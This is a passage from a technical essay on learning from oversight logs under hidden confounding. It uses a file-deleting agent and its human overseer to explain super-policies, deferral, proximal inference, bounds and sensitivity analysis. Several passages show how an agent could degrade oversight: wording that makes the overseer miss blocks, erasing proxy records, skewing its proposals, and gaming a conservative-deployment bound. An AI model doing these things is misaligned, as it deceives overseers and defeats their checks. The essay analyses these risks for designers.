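Wang and colleagues state a stricter condition for beating both: the human's choice must be wrong on average in both directions for the same kind of case. That condition is necessary when there is only one kind of case, but this example shows that it isn't when there are several. Here the overseer is right to block expensive folders and wrong only to let cheap ones through.

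A super-policy has the final say, which is awkward if the human is there to keep the agent safe. In the physician example, the whole gain comes from overruling the human. In the archiving example, the agent never overrules a block and only archives additional folders. Designers could therefore let the agent add caution but not remove it, and in the archiving example they would lose nothing. The guarantee of never doing worse would then hold only relative to the overseer's own decisions.

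The signal is also worth less if the agent influences what the overseer sees. When the agent uses the wording that makes the overseer miss half of what it would usually block, following the signal loses 17.6 points, so the signal is worth 2.4 points instead of 4.8.

### Leaving some cases to the human

A simpler way to use a human's hidden information is to let the human decide the cases where that information matters most. *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning* (Gao and Yin, 2023) jointly trains a policy for the cases the algorithm handles and a router that decides which cases go to a human expert. The router should send a case to the human when the human's expected result, minus a penalty for their time, is better than the algorithm's. In the deletion example, sending every proposal to the overseer is worthwhile if the penalty per review is less than 4.8 points.

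The difficulty is estimating how well the algorithm would do alone. In Gao and Yin's example, half of all cases gain 2 with a treatment and nothing without it, while the others gain nothing with it and 1 without it. Experts choose correctly 80% of the time, for an average gain of 1.2. Treating everybody would gain only 1.0 on average, but the treated cases in the log gained 1.6, because the experts mostly treated those who benefit. An algorithm that ignored this selection would expect 1.6 from treating everybody and wrongly replace the experts. Gao and Yin's method assumes a limit on how strongly hidden information affects the experts' choices and judges the algorithm by the worst result within that limit. In this example the worst result is 1.0, which is below the experts' 1.2, so the experts keep the task.

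Gao and Yin prove that if the true influence lies within the assumed limit, and the method still predicts an improvement over a baseline policy, then with enough data the improvement is very likely real. They prove a similar result for improvement over the humans.

In the first simulation, the combined system beat both the baseline policy and the simulated experts when the assumed limit was close to the true one, but brought no improvement when it was far too low. An equally cautious algorithm without experts almost never beat them. In tests based on loan applications and the International Stroke Trial, the system did best with the correct limit and still improved on the baseline when the limit was too high. A version that could choose between experts did better when their knowledge differed.

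These results provide little evidence about real experts. The loan and stroke data were real, but the decisions were simulated. Another test used the responses of five people who had labelled sentences as scientific or not, but Gao and Yin created the confounding by deleting selected cases.

Deferral also uses less of the information than a super-policy does. Handing a case to Zhang and Bareinboim's physician would never help, because the physician's choices are useful only to someone who is free to reverse them. But deferral leaves the overseer's decisions intact, which may matter more. The router sees only recorded facts, though, so an agent that writes its own descriptions could influence which of its proposals reach the overseer.

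### Two proxies for one hidden fact

Epidemiologists sometimes test for hidden confounding with a negative control, such as an outcome that the treatment can't affect. If the treatment appears to affect it anyway, something hidden probably connects them. Kalimouttou and colleagues ran this type of check when they searched for effects that shouldn't exist. Proximal causal inference uses two such variables to correct the estimate. Wang and colleagues rely on it to learn super-policies from a log, without an experiment.

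One variable, the action proxy Z, is related to the hidden fact and may influence the decision, but has no direct effect on the outcome. The other, the outcome proxy W, is also related to the hidden fact, but neither the decision nor Z affects it. W and Z must be unrelated to each other given the hidden fact.

For the overseer, Z could be whether a folder's project appears on a list of current projects that the overseer consults. W could be whether the file system recorded somebody opening the folder in the past week, provided the overseer doesn't look at that record. Suppose the list includes 80% of in-use folders and 20% of unused ones, and the file system shows a recent opening for 90% of in-use folders and 15% of unused ones. The 740 folders that the agent deleted then look like this:

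| | On the list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Folders deleted | 160 | 580 |
| Recently opened | 36 | 90 |
| Harms | 20 | 32 |

Adjusting for W and Z as if they were ordinary recorded facts gives a 10.6% harm rate for deletion, about half the true 20%. The estimate is too low because, among folders with the same W and Z values, the ones the overseer let through are still less likely to be in use.

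The proximal method instead looks for a bridge function, q, which assigns a number to each value of W so that the average of those numbers equals the chance of harm, whatever the hidden fact is:

E[q(W) | hidden fact, deleted] = P(harm | hidden fact, deleted)

Nobody can check this equation directly, since the hidden fact isn't in the log. But the same relation must hold among listed and unlisted folders, which gives two equations:

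36 q(opened) + 124 q(not opened) = 20

90 q(opened) + 490 q(not opened) = 32

The solution is 0.90 for recently opened folders and −0.10 for the others. These are not probabilities, and one of them is negative, but they average out correctly. Of all 1,000 folders, 300 were recently opened, so

P(harm | do(delete)) = 0.30 × 0.90 − 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.20

The method also shows how often deleting the 260 blocked folders would have caused harm, which the agent's own experiments could not show. Of those folders, 174 were recently opened, and the same calculation gives a harm rate of 56.9%.

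The equations have a single solution only if any difference between hidden situations leaves some trace in the proxies, a requirement Wang and colleagues call completeness. A list unrelated to folder use, for example, would give the same equation twice. Two-valued proxies like these also can't generally separate three hidden situations, such as a folder being unused, opened occasionally, or needed for a deadline today.

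Even when completeness holds, the estimate may be very imprecise. Recent openings are only 7 percentage points more common among listed deletions than unlisted ones, and the standard error of that gap is 3.6 points with 1,000 proposals and about 0.4 with 100,000. Positivity must also hold, because the equations use only deleted folders.

Wang and colleagues tried the method on 13,011 deteriorating patients in 48 UK hospitals, 4,934 of whom doctors had recommended for intensive care. They used an early-warning score as the action proxy and signs of an imminent cardiac arrest as the outcome proxy. On a scale where 100 means every patient survives the first week, the estimated value of the super-policy was 88.7, compared with 88.2 for a policy using only the basic recorded facts. The standard errors were around 0.3. The evaluation also relied on the same proxies as the training, so it can't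 show whether the proxies are valid.

On a second set of intensive-care data, the super-policy did no better than an ordinary one. Wang and colleagues found that a model could predict the doctors' actions from the recorded facts with over 99% accuracy, so the actions probably carried little information beyond those facts.

### Proxies that the agent can affect

An agent that manages files can change the records used as proxies, and its proposals determine which cases the log contains. In each row of this table, the designers apply the calculation above without noticing that something has changed.

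| What happens | Estimated harm from deletion | True harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing affects the proxies | 20% | 20% |
| Archiving a folder counts as opening it | 28.6% | 20% |
| A new agent erases half the records of recent openings, and designers reuse the old bridge function | 5% | 20% |
| The agent makes backups that halve the risk for listed folders | 7.0% | 13.2% |
| The agent proposes no folder that is both listed and recently opened | 5.5% | 10.0% |

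The archiving and erasing cases affect the outcome proxy. Designers can avoid the archiving error by saving the record of openings before the overseer decides. If the agent erases records at random, refitting the bridge function to the new log restores the correct 20%, though less precisely. If it mainly erases records for folders the overseer would otherwise block, W no longer depends on folder use alone, and refitting may not help.

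The backups violate the condition on the action proxy. The list now affects harm directly, because the agent reads it and takes more care. Hiding the list from the agent would prevent this, but it would also make the agent less careful.

The last case is the hardest to avoid, because a sensible agent would skip folders that look in use on both measures. Among the proposals that remain, a listed folder is never a recently opened one, so W and Z are related even after conditioning on folder use. This is collider bias again, and it comes from the agent's choice of cases, so keeping the proxies out of its control isn't enough. The agent would have to choose its proposals without seeing both proxies, or the designers would have to model that choice.

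### When the overseer leaves

An agent that follows the overseer's signal needs the overseer to remain present. Wang and colleagues state this requirement for super-policies, and it applies to deferral too. If the overseer leaves and the agent treats the absence of a block as approval, it will delete everything and cause harm 20% of the time instead of the 7.0% it expects.

Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, study a related mistake in agents that learn by copying an expert. A human driver who has heard the weather forecast slows down when there may be ice. A car trained on recordings of such drivers, but not given the forecast, may infer from its own high speed that there can't be any ice. The driver's speed was evidence about the ice because the driver had heard the forecast, but the car chose its speed without that information.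 Earlier researchers called this mistake causal delusion.

Their numerical example has five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. An imitator picks a machine at random and loses. If it treats its own choice as though the expert had made it, its belief that it has found the best machine rises from 20% to 33%, when it should fall to 7.7%. In Vuorio and colleagues' simulations, such imitators tended to keep playing whichever machine they had tried first.

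The remedy is to treat the agent's own past actions as do() and learn only from how the environment responded. With θ for the hidden fact, the agent's belief after several steps is proportional to

P(θ) × Π P(next state | state, action, θ)

Vuorio and colleagues' imitator doesn't use the expert's probability of choosing each action when it infers the hidden fact. They prove that its policy can in theory be learned from demonstrations alone, given infinitely many demonstrations of infinite length, in which the hidden fact stays the same throughout each one and every situation keeps recurring. Their practical method also lets the imitator explore the environment.

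An agent that used to work under an overseer could make the same mistake. When the overseer could block deletions, ten unblocked deletions on one drive were good evidence that the drive was inactive. Without an overseer, ten deletions are evidence of this only if somebody would have complained by now about deletions on an active drive. Exploring also does more damage here than it does with slot machines, because the agent learns which folders matter by deleting them.

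The agent can still use a proxy that remains available after the overseer has gone. With the bridge function, designers can calculate that deletion would cause harm for 42.5% of listed folders and 9.4% of unlisted ones. If the agent archives the listed folders and deletes the rest, its average loss is 16.4 points, closer to the 15.2 it achieved with the overseer than to the 20 it would face with no signal. This works as long as somebody keeps the list accurate. But once the agent follows the rule, its log no longer contains deletions of listed folders, so the designers can't use it to check whether the 42.5% still holds.

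## Bounding the error when the hidden information stays hidden

All the remedies so far need something besides the ordinary log, such as the overseer's reasons, a coin, a second overseer or a pair of proxies. Designers who have none of these can't calculate the effect of blocking, but they can work out a range that must contain it. (The calculations on the deletion example below do not come from any source.)

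### Bounds without assumptions

The agent deleted 740 folders, and 52 of those deletions caused harm. Nobody knows what deletion would have done to the 260 folders the overseer blocked. At best none of them would have led to harm, and at worst all of them would. If the agent had deleted all 1,000, the number of harms would therefore lie between 52 and 52 + 260 = 312, or between 5.2% and 31.2%. If the overseer had blocked all 1,000, it would lie between 74 and 74 + 740 = 814, or between 7.4% and 81.4%. For any action a,

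P(harm and a) ≤ P(harm | do(a)) ≤ P(harm and a) + 1 − P(a)

Both ranges contain the true rates of 20% and 10%, but they don't show whether blocking lowers or raises the harm rate. Blocking could lower it by as much as 23.8 percentage points or raise it by as much as 76.2.

*Leveraging diverse offline data in POMDPs with unobserved confounders* (Azizi, Boeken and colleagues, 2024) shows that the width of such a range depends only on how often the log contains the action. The range is 26 points wide for deletion and 74 for blocking, and collecting more proposals does not narrow it. With two actions, the widths always add up to 100, and the range for the effect always includes zero. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) therefore describes bounds of this type, which go back to the economist Charles Manski,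 as too conservative to show which of two actions is better.

The bounds are still enough to answer some questions. For example, a company that tolerates harm in at most 5% of cases can use this log to rule out unsupervised deletion without knowing anything about the overseer. But the outcome must have a known best and worst value. If a lost folder could cost any amount of money, there would be no upper limit.

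Logs from different overseers narrow the range, because the true rate must lie within the bounds from each. With the strict and lenient overseers from earlier, who review the same mix of folders, the combined range is 8.6% to 26.6% for deletion and 8.2% to 65.2% for blocking. These ranges overlap, so either action could still have the higher rate. Azizi and colleagues prove, for a simple case with two actions, that the ranges can become almost arbitrarily narrow if each log concentrates on a different action. But an overseer who lets nearly everything through allows nearly as much harm as having no overseer, so the designers might as well run an experiment.

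Making a weak assumption about the overseer's judgement takes less effort. Suppose the designers assume only that the folders the overseer blocks would, on average, be at least as risky as the others if all were deleted, and also if all were archived. Deleting the blocked folders would then cause harm at least 7.0% of the time, and archiving the others would cause harm at most 28.5% of the time. The effect of blocking on the rate of harm now lies between a reduction of 23.8 percentage points and an increase of 21.4. That increase is the effect the agent would naively read off the log, and it is now the worst case.

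### E-values

Epidemiologists more often ask how strong hidden confounding would have to be to explain a result. Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding's E-value, which *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* describes, answers this with a single number. Suppose a hidden fact is a times as common among blocked folders as among the others, and makes harm b times as likely. It can then distort the risk ratio by a factor of at most

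ab / (a + b − 1)

The E-value is the value that a and b would both need for this factor to account for the whole observed risk ratio, RR:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

If a ratio is below 1, the analyst inverts it before calculating the E-value. The misleading ratio in the deletion log is 28.5% / 7.0% = 4.05, so its E-value is 4.05 + √(4.05 × 3.05), or about 7.6.

That is very high by clinical standards. *Associations of suffering with facets of health and well-being among working adults* reports E-values from 1.06 to 2.44 and describes results with values of 1.58 and 1.69 as somewhat robust. Nearly all the values in *Positive affect during adolescence and health and well-being in adulthood* lie between 1 and 2.6. Outside medicine, *Too threatened to try*, a study of why scientists neglect some species of rays and skates, reports E-values of about 6 and 18 for its two largest effects. It considers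 confounding that strong implausible for any single unmeasured variable.

The overseer's blocks halve the risk of harm, though a reader used to such figures might conclude that they cause it. Folder use is 25.6 times as common among blocked folders as among the others, and it makes harm 16 times as likely. Both numbers are well above 7.6. Together they could distort the risk ratio by a factor of up to 10.1, and here they raise it from a true value of 0.5 to 4.05, a factor of 8.1.

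Even lower E-values can be falsely reassuring in medicine. The adjusted risk ratio of 1.61 for digoxin has an E-value of 2.6, at the top of the usual clinical range, yet the randomised trials found no effect on deaths. The hidden confounding may have been somewhat weaker than that, though, because the trials enrolled a different mix of patients.

### Limiting the overseer's hidden knowledge

The marginal sensitivity model limits how much hidden information can influence the decision. *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (2021) defines it as the assumption that, among cases with the same recorded facts x, knowing the hidden facts u can change the odds of treatment by at most a fixed factor. With Γ for that factor,

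1/Γ ≤ odds(blocked | x, u) / odds(blocked | x) ≤ Γ

where the odds are the probability of a block divided by the probability of no block. If Γ is 1, the hidden facts make no difference to the decision. In the deletion example, the odds of a block are 0.26 / 0.74 = 0.35 overall and 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 for an in-use folder, so the overseer's knowledge shifts them by a factor of 25.6.

This is the same 25.6 as in the previous calculation, and by Bayes' theorem it has to be. *Data-Driven Influence Functions for Optimization-Based Causal Inference* (2022) notes that a limit on the odds of treatment also limits how far the unseen outcomes can differ from the seen ones. For the deletion log, let r be the 7.0% harm rate among deleted folders, and h the rate the blocked folders would have had if the agent had deleted them. Then

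r/Γ ≤ h ≤ the smaller of Γr and 1 − (1 − r)/Γ

The second upper limit applies because harmless deletions also can't become more than Γ times rarer. The lower limit takes this simple form when r is below one half. Averaging h with the 740 observed cases, and doing the same for blocking, gives these ranges.

| Γ | Harm if the agent deletes everything | Harm if the overseer blocks everything | Effect of blocking, in points |
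|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0% | 28.5% | +21.4 |
| 2 | 6.1% to 8.9% | 17.9% to 49.5% | +9.1 to +43.4 |
| 3 | 5.8% to 10.7% | 14.4% to 63.8% | +3.7 to +57.9 |
| 10 | 5.4% to 23.5% | 9.5% to 76.1% | −14.0 to +70.7 |
| 25.6 | 5.3% to 30.3% | 8.2% to 79.3% | −22.0 to +74.1 |
| No limit | 5.2% to 31.2% | 7.4% to 81.4% | −23.8 to +76.2 |

The analysis supports the false conclusion that blocking causes harm until Γ reaches 4.05, which equals the risk ratio. The ranges don't include the true rates until Γ is about 8.1. At the correct value of 25.6, they are hardly narrower than the bounds computed without any assumptions. *Distributionally Robust Causal Inference with Observational Data* (2022) warns more generally that the model becomes uninformative when hidden factors affect the outcome strongly enough to require a large Γ.

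An overseer who knows more produces a larger Γ. The overseers in the next table all block 260 of the 1,000 folders, and the true risk ratio is 0.5 in every row.

| In-use folders blocked, of 200 | Recorded risk ratio | E-value | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 (by lottery) | 0.50 | 3.4 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.12 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 180 | 4.05 | 7.6 | 25.6 |
| 190 | 4.97 | 9.4 | 54 |
| 200 | 6.27 | 12.0 | No finite value |

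The E-value is only 3.4 for the lottery's record, which is correct, and 12.0 for the best overseer's record, which is the most misleading. A high E-value is therefore not reassuring when the overseer may know a great deal that isn't in the log.

Clinical researchers can often defend a small Γ because the chart records many of the doctor's reasons, so only what remains after adjusting for them is hidden. But an overseer may be there because it knows something the agent doesn't. Logging some of the overseer's reasons would reduce Γ, and logging all of them would reduce it to 1.

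Designers also need to check which version of the parameter a paper uses. The marginal model compares the odds for one case with the average, while an older model by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum compares the odds for two cases with the same recorded facts. *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (2017) compares the two models. For in-use and unused folders, the ratio in Rosenbaum's model is 9 / (1/9) = 81.

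*An average-case sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* (2022) reports the criticism that the worst-case parameter is too pessimistic because a single kind of case can determine it. In the example, the odds shift by a factor of 25.6 for a fifth of the folders and by 3.2 for the rest. The paper proposes limiting an average measure of confounding instead. The resulting bounds depend less on a few extreme cases, but somebody still has to choose the limit.

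### Several decisions in a row

The uncertainty can multiply when an agent makes a sequence of proposals. Namkoong and colleagues show that even slight confounding at each decision can give an evaluation a bias that grows exponentially with the number of decisions. By contrast, *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives bounds for tasks that never end.

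Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, traces the disagreement to whether the hidden facts persist. If they are new at every step, the recorded states still form an ordinary Markov decision process, so an analyst can bound each step separately and carry the result forward. If they persist, the error at one step can reinforce the error at the next.

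Suppose an agent proposes ten deletions in a session, the overseer lets each through with a probability of 74% whatever has happened so far, and Γ is 2. Bruns-Smith's formula says that the correct weight for a let-through step lies between

0.74 + 0.26/2 = 0.87 and 0.74 + 0.26 × 2 = 1.26

times the weight an analyst would use if nothing were hidden. Over ten steps the product lies between 0.25 and 10.1. Suppose also that 7.0% of the deletions that went through caused harm, independently of one another, so about 52% of the sessions without a block contained at least one harm. The designers want to know how often that would happen if no session had any blocks. If each folder's hidden status is unrelated to the last, the answer lies between 47% and 60%. If one hidden fact, such as who is using the drive, may affect the whole session, this method gives only a range from 13% to 88%.

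Bruns-Smith thinks that hidden facts in medicine almost always persist from one step to the next, and that existing bounds for that case are too wide to use. For hidden facts that are new at each step, he gets narrower bounds by letting experts set a limit on how much those facts can change what happens next.

Namkoong and colleagues instead assume that hidden information affects only one decision. Their main example is sepsis, where an unrecorded illness may influence whether doctors start antibiotics on arrival, while later treatment follows protocols based on recorded measurements. In simulations of sepsis and autism treatment, their bounds were often narrow enough to choose between policies. The same assumption could hold for oversight if a person approved the agent's overall plan and a program with fully logged inputs then checked each step.

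### Learning from the worst case

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, build assumption-free bounds into a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns the values Q-learning would otherwise keep in a table. Their version, Causal-DQN, learns a lower limit on the value of each action from a demonstrator's record. With s for the state, x for the action, r for the average recorded reward and c for the lowest possible reward, it is

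Q(s, x) = P(x | s) × [r + γ × average of max Q(s′, x′)] + (1 − P(x | s)) × [c + γ × min over s′ of max Q(s′, x′)]

Each maximum runs over the next action x′. The first term covers the cases where the demonstrator took the action, and it uses what happened next. The second covers all other cases and assumes the worst reward followed by the worst possible next state.

Li and colleagues tested it on twelve Atari games in which the demonstrator saw the whole screen and the learners saw it with parts masked. In Pong, for example, the mask hid the opponent. The demonstrator hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so shots to the centre looked better in the recorded data than they were.

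They compared Causal-DQN with three ordinary DQNs, training each for a million steps. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator 1, the average scores were:

| Learner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Causal-DQN | 1.04 |
| DQN playing the masked game itself | 0.13 |
| DQN learning from the demonstrator | 0.10 |
| The same, with memory | 0.09 |

Causal-DQN beat the demonstrator in seven games, and Li and colleagues suggest the demonstrator was relying on irrelevant details. They also report that the DQN that played for itself usually began to improve after about three million steps, so its 0.13 partly reflects the short training.

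The margin over the other two is large, but confounding may not explain all of it. A DQN that learns only from another player's actions can overrate actions it has rarely seen, even if nothing is hidden. None of the three baselines corrects for this, and none simply copies the demonstrator. The proof also assumes that the hidden facts are new at every step, whereas the opponent's position in Pong changes gradually. Finally, the masks were meant to cover details that the demonstrator used but a good player didn't need, while an overseer's hidden information is often what matters most.

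The deletion example shows what can go wrong in that case. If harm counts as −1 and everything else as 0, the worst-case value is −0.312 for deletion and −0.814 for archiving. The agent would choose deletion, which causes harm twice as often as archiving. The guarantee of at most 31.2% harm is correct, but deletion scores higher mainly because it is more common in the log. Favouring common actions helps when the demonstrator is good and the agent can do well by copying its usual behaviour. Here, the overseer's usual action is safe only because the overseer makes exceptions for folders in use.

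### A head start for online learning

Even when the bounds are too wide to choose an action, an agent can use them to decide where to begin experimenting. Azizi and colleagues combine them with posterior sampling, in which the agent keeps a probability distribution over possible environments, draws one before each episode and follows the best policy for it. Their agent starts by discarding every environment outside the bounds. In three small test environments, it lost less reward than an agent that started without the log, and most of the difference arose in the first few episodes. Adding a second log from a different policy helped considerably.

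Correct bounds can still make the agent's first choice worse. Suppose the agent now works without the overseer and treats all harm rates within the bounds as equally likely. Archiving is in fact safer, but it will look safer in the agent's first draw only 15% of the time, compared with 50% if the agent had never seen the log.

The advantage is also temporary. *Provably Efficient Causal Reinforcement Learning with Confounded Observational Data* (Wang, Yang and Wang, 2021) reports that, in the long run, an earlier method that used only such bounds has the same regret as learning online from scratch. The paper's own method keeps a lasting advantage, but it requires enough recorded information to correct the confounding.

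Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, use upper bounds instead. From a confounded log, they estimate the highest value φ(s) that each state could have, then add a bonus to the agent's reward as it moves from state s to s′:

new reward = reward + γφ(s′) − φ(s)

This draws the agent towards promising states. The bonuses largely cancel over a sequence of steps, so they don't change which policy is best. An error in φ can therefore slow learning without changing the ideal result, which matters because the method has to approximate the bounds when actions are continuous.

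They tested this on six simulated robot tasks, hiding one or more sensor readings from the agent to create 18 settings. All scores are relative to those of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous actions, trained without a bonus.

| Method | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| SAC without a bonus | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bonus from conservative Q-learning | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Bonus from a learned reward function (T-REX) | 0.96 | 0.98 |
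| SAC with memory | 1.93 | 0.89 |
| Bonus from causal upper bounds | 1.29 | 1.09 |

The 9% median improvement is more representative than the 29% mean, because about half of the mean improvement comes from one setting in which the agent scored nearly four times the baseline. SAC with memory did far better in a few settings, probably because it could infer the missing readings from earlier ones, but worse in most others. The causal bonus helped most when the hidden reading directly affected the reward. The bonus made no difference when Juliani and colleagues hid all four joint and torso angles of a hopping robot.

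### When the agent or the overseer changes

Assumption-free bounds remain correct for the proposals that produced the log, even if the overseer later becomes stricter or leaves, but they don't cover a different mix of proposals. For example, if half the folders that a retrained agent proposes to delete are in use, unsupervised deletion causes harm 42.5% of the time, above the old upper bound of 31.2%.

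A sensitivity parameter is more fragile because it also depends on how the overseer decides. Suppose designers audit an overseer who blocks 100 of the 200 in-use folders and 160 unused ones. They find that Γ is 2.8 and use 3 to be safe. The overseer then gets a better search tool and starts blocking 180 in-use folders and 80 unused ones. With Γ still at 3, the designers would calculate that blocking raises harm by at least 3.7 points, when blocking actually lowers harm by 10. Out-of-date propensities cause a similar error, but here the designers would also believe they had allowed for hidden information.

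Γ can rise even if the overseer follows the same rule. If only 5% of the folders a better agent proposes are in use, the overall odds of a block fall, and Γ goes from 25.6 to 55. Rosenbaum's ratio stays at 81 because it compares the two kinds of folder directly. Designers who expect the agent's proposals to change could therefore set their limit on Rosenbaum's ratio, and repeat the audit whenever the overseer gets new information or tools.

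An agent may also learn to improve the bound without making its actions safer. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes conservative deployment, acting only when the lower limit on a policy's value exceeds a threshold. For deletion, the equivalent is to require that the upper limit on harm be low. If the agent adopts the wording that makes the overseer miss half of what it would otherwise block, harm under oversight rises and the rate of unsupervised harm stays the same. But the log then contains fewer blocks, so the upper limit on unsupervised harm falls from 31.2% to 25.6%. A company with a threshold of 30% would reject the agent with its original wording and approve it with the new wording.

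Designers can remove the direct incentive by keeping the bound out of the agent's reward. But if they test many versions and release the one with the best bound, they may still select one that hides more from the overseer.
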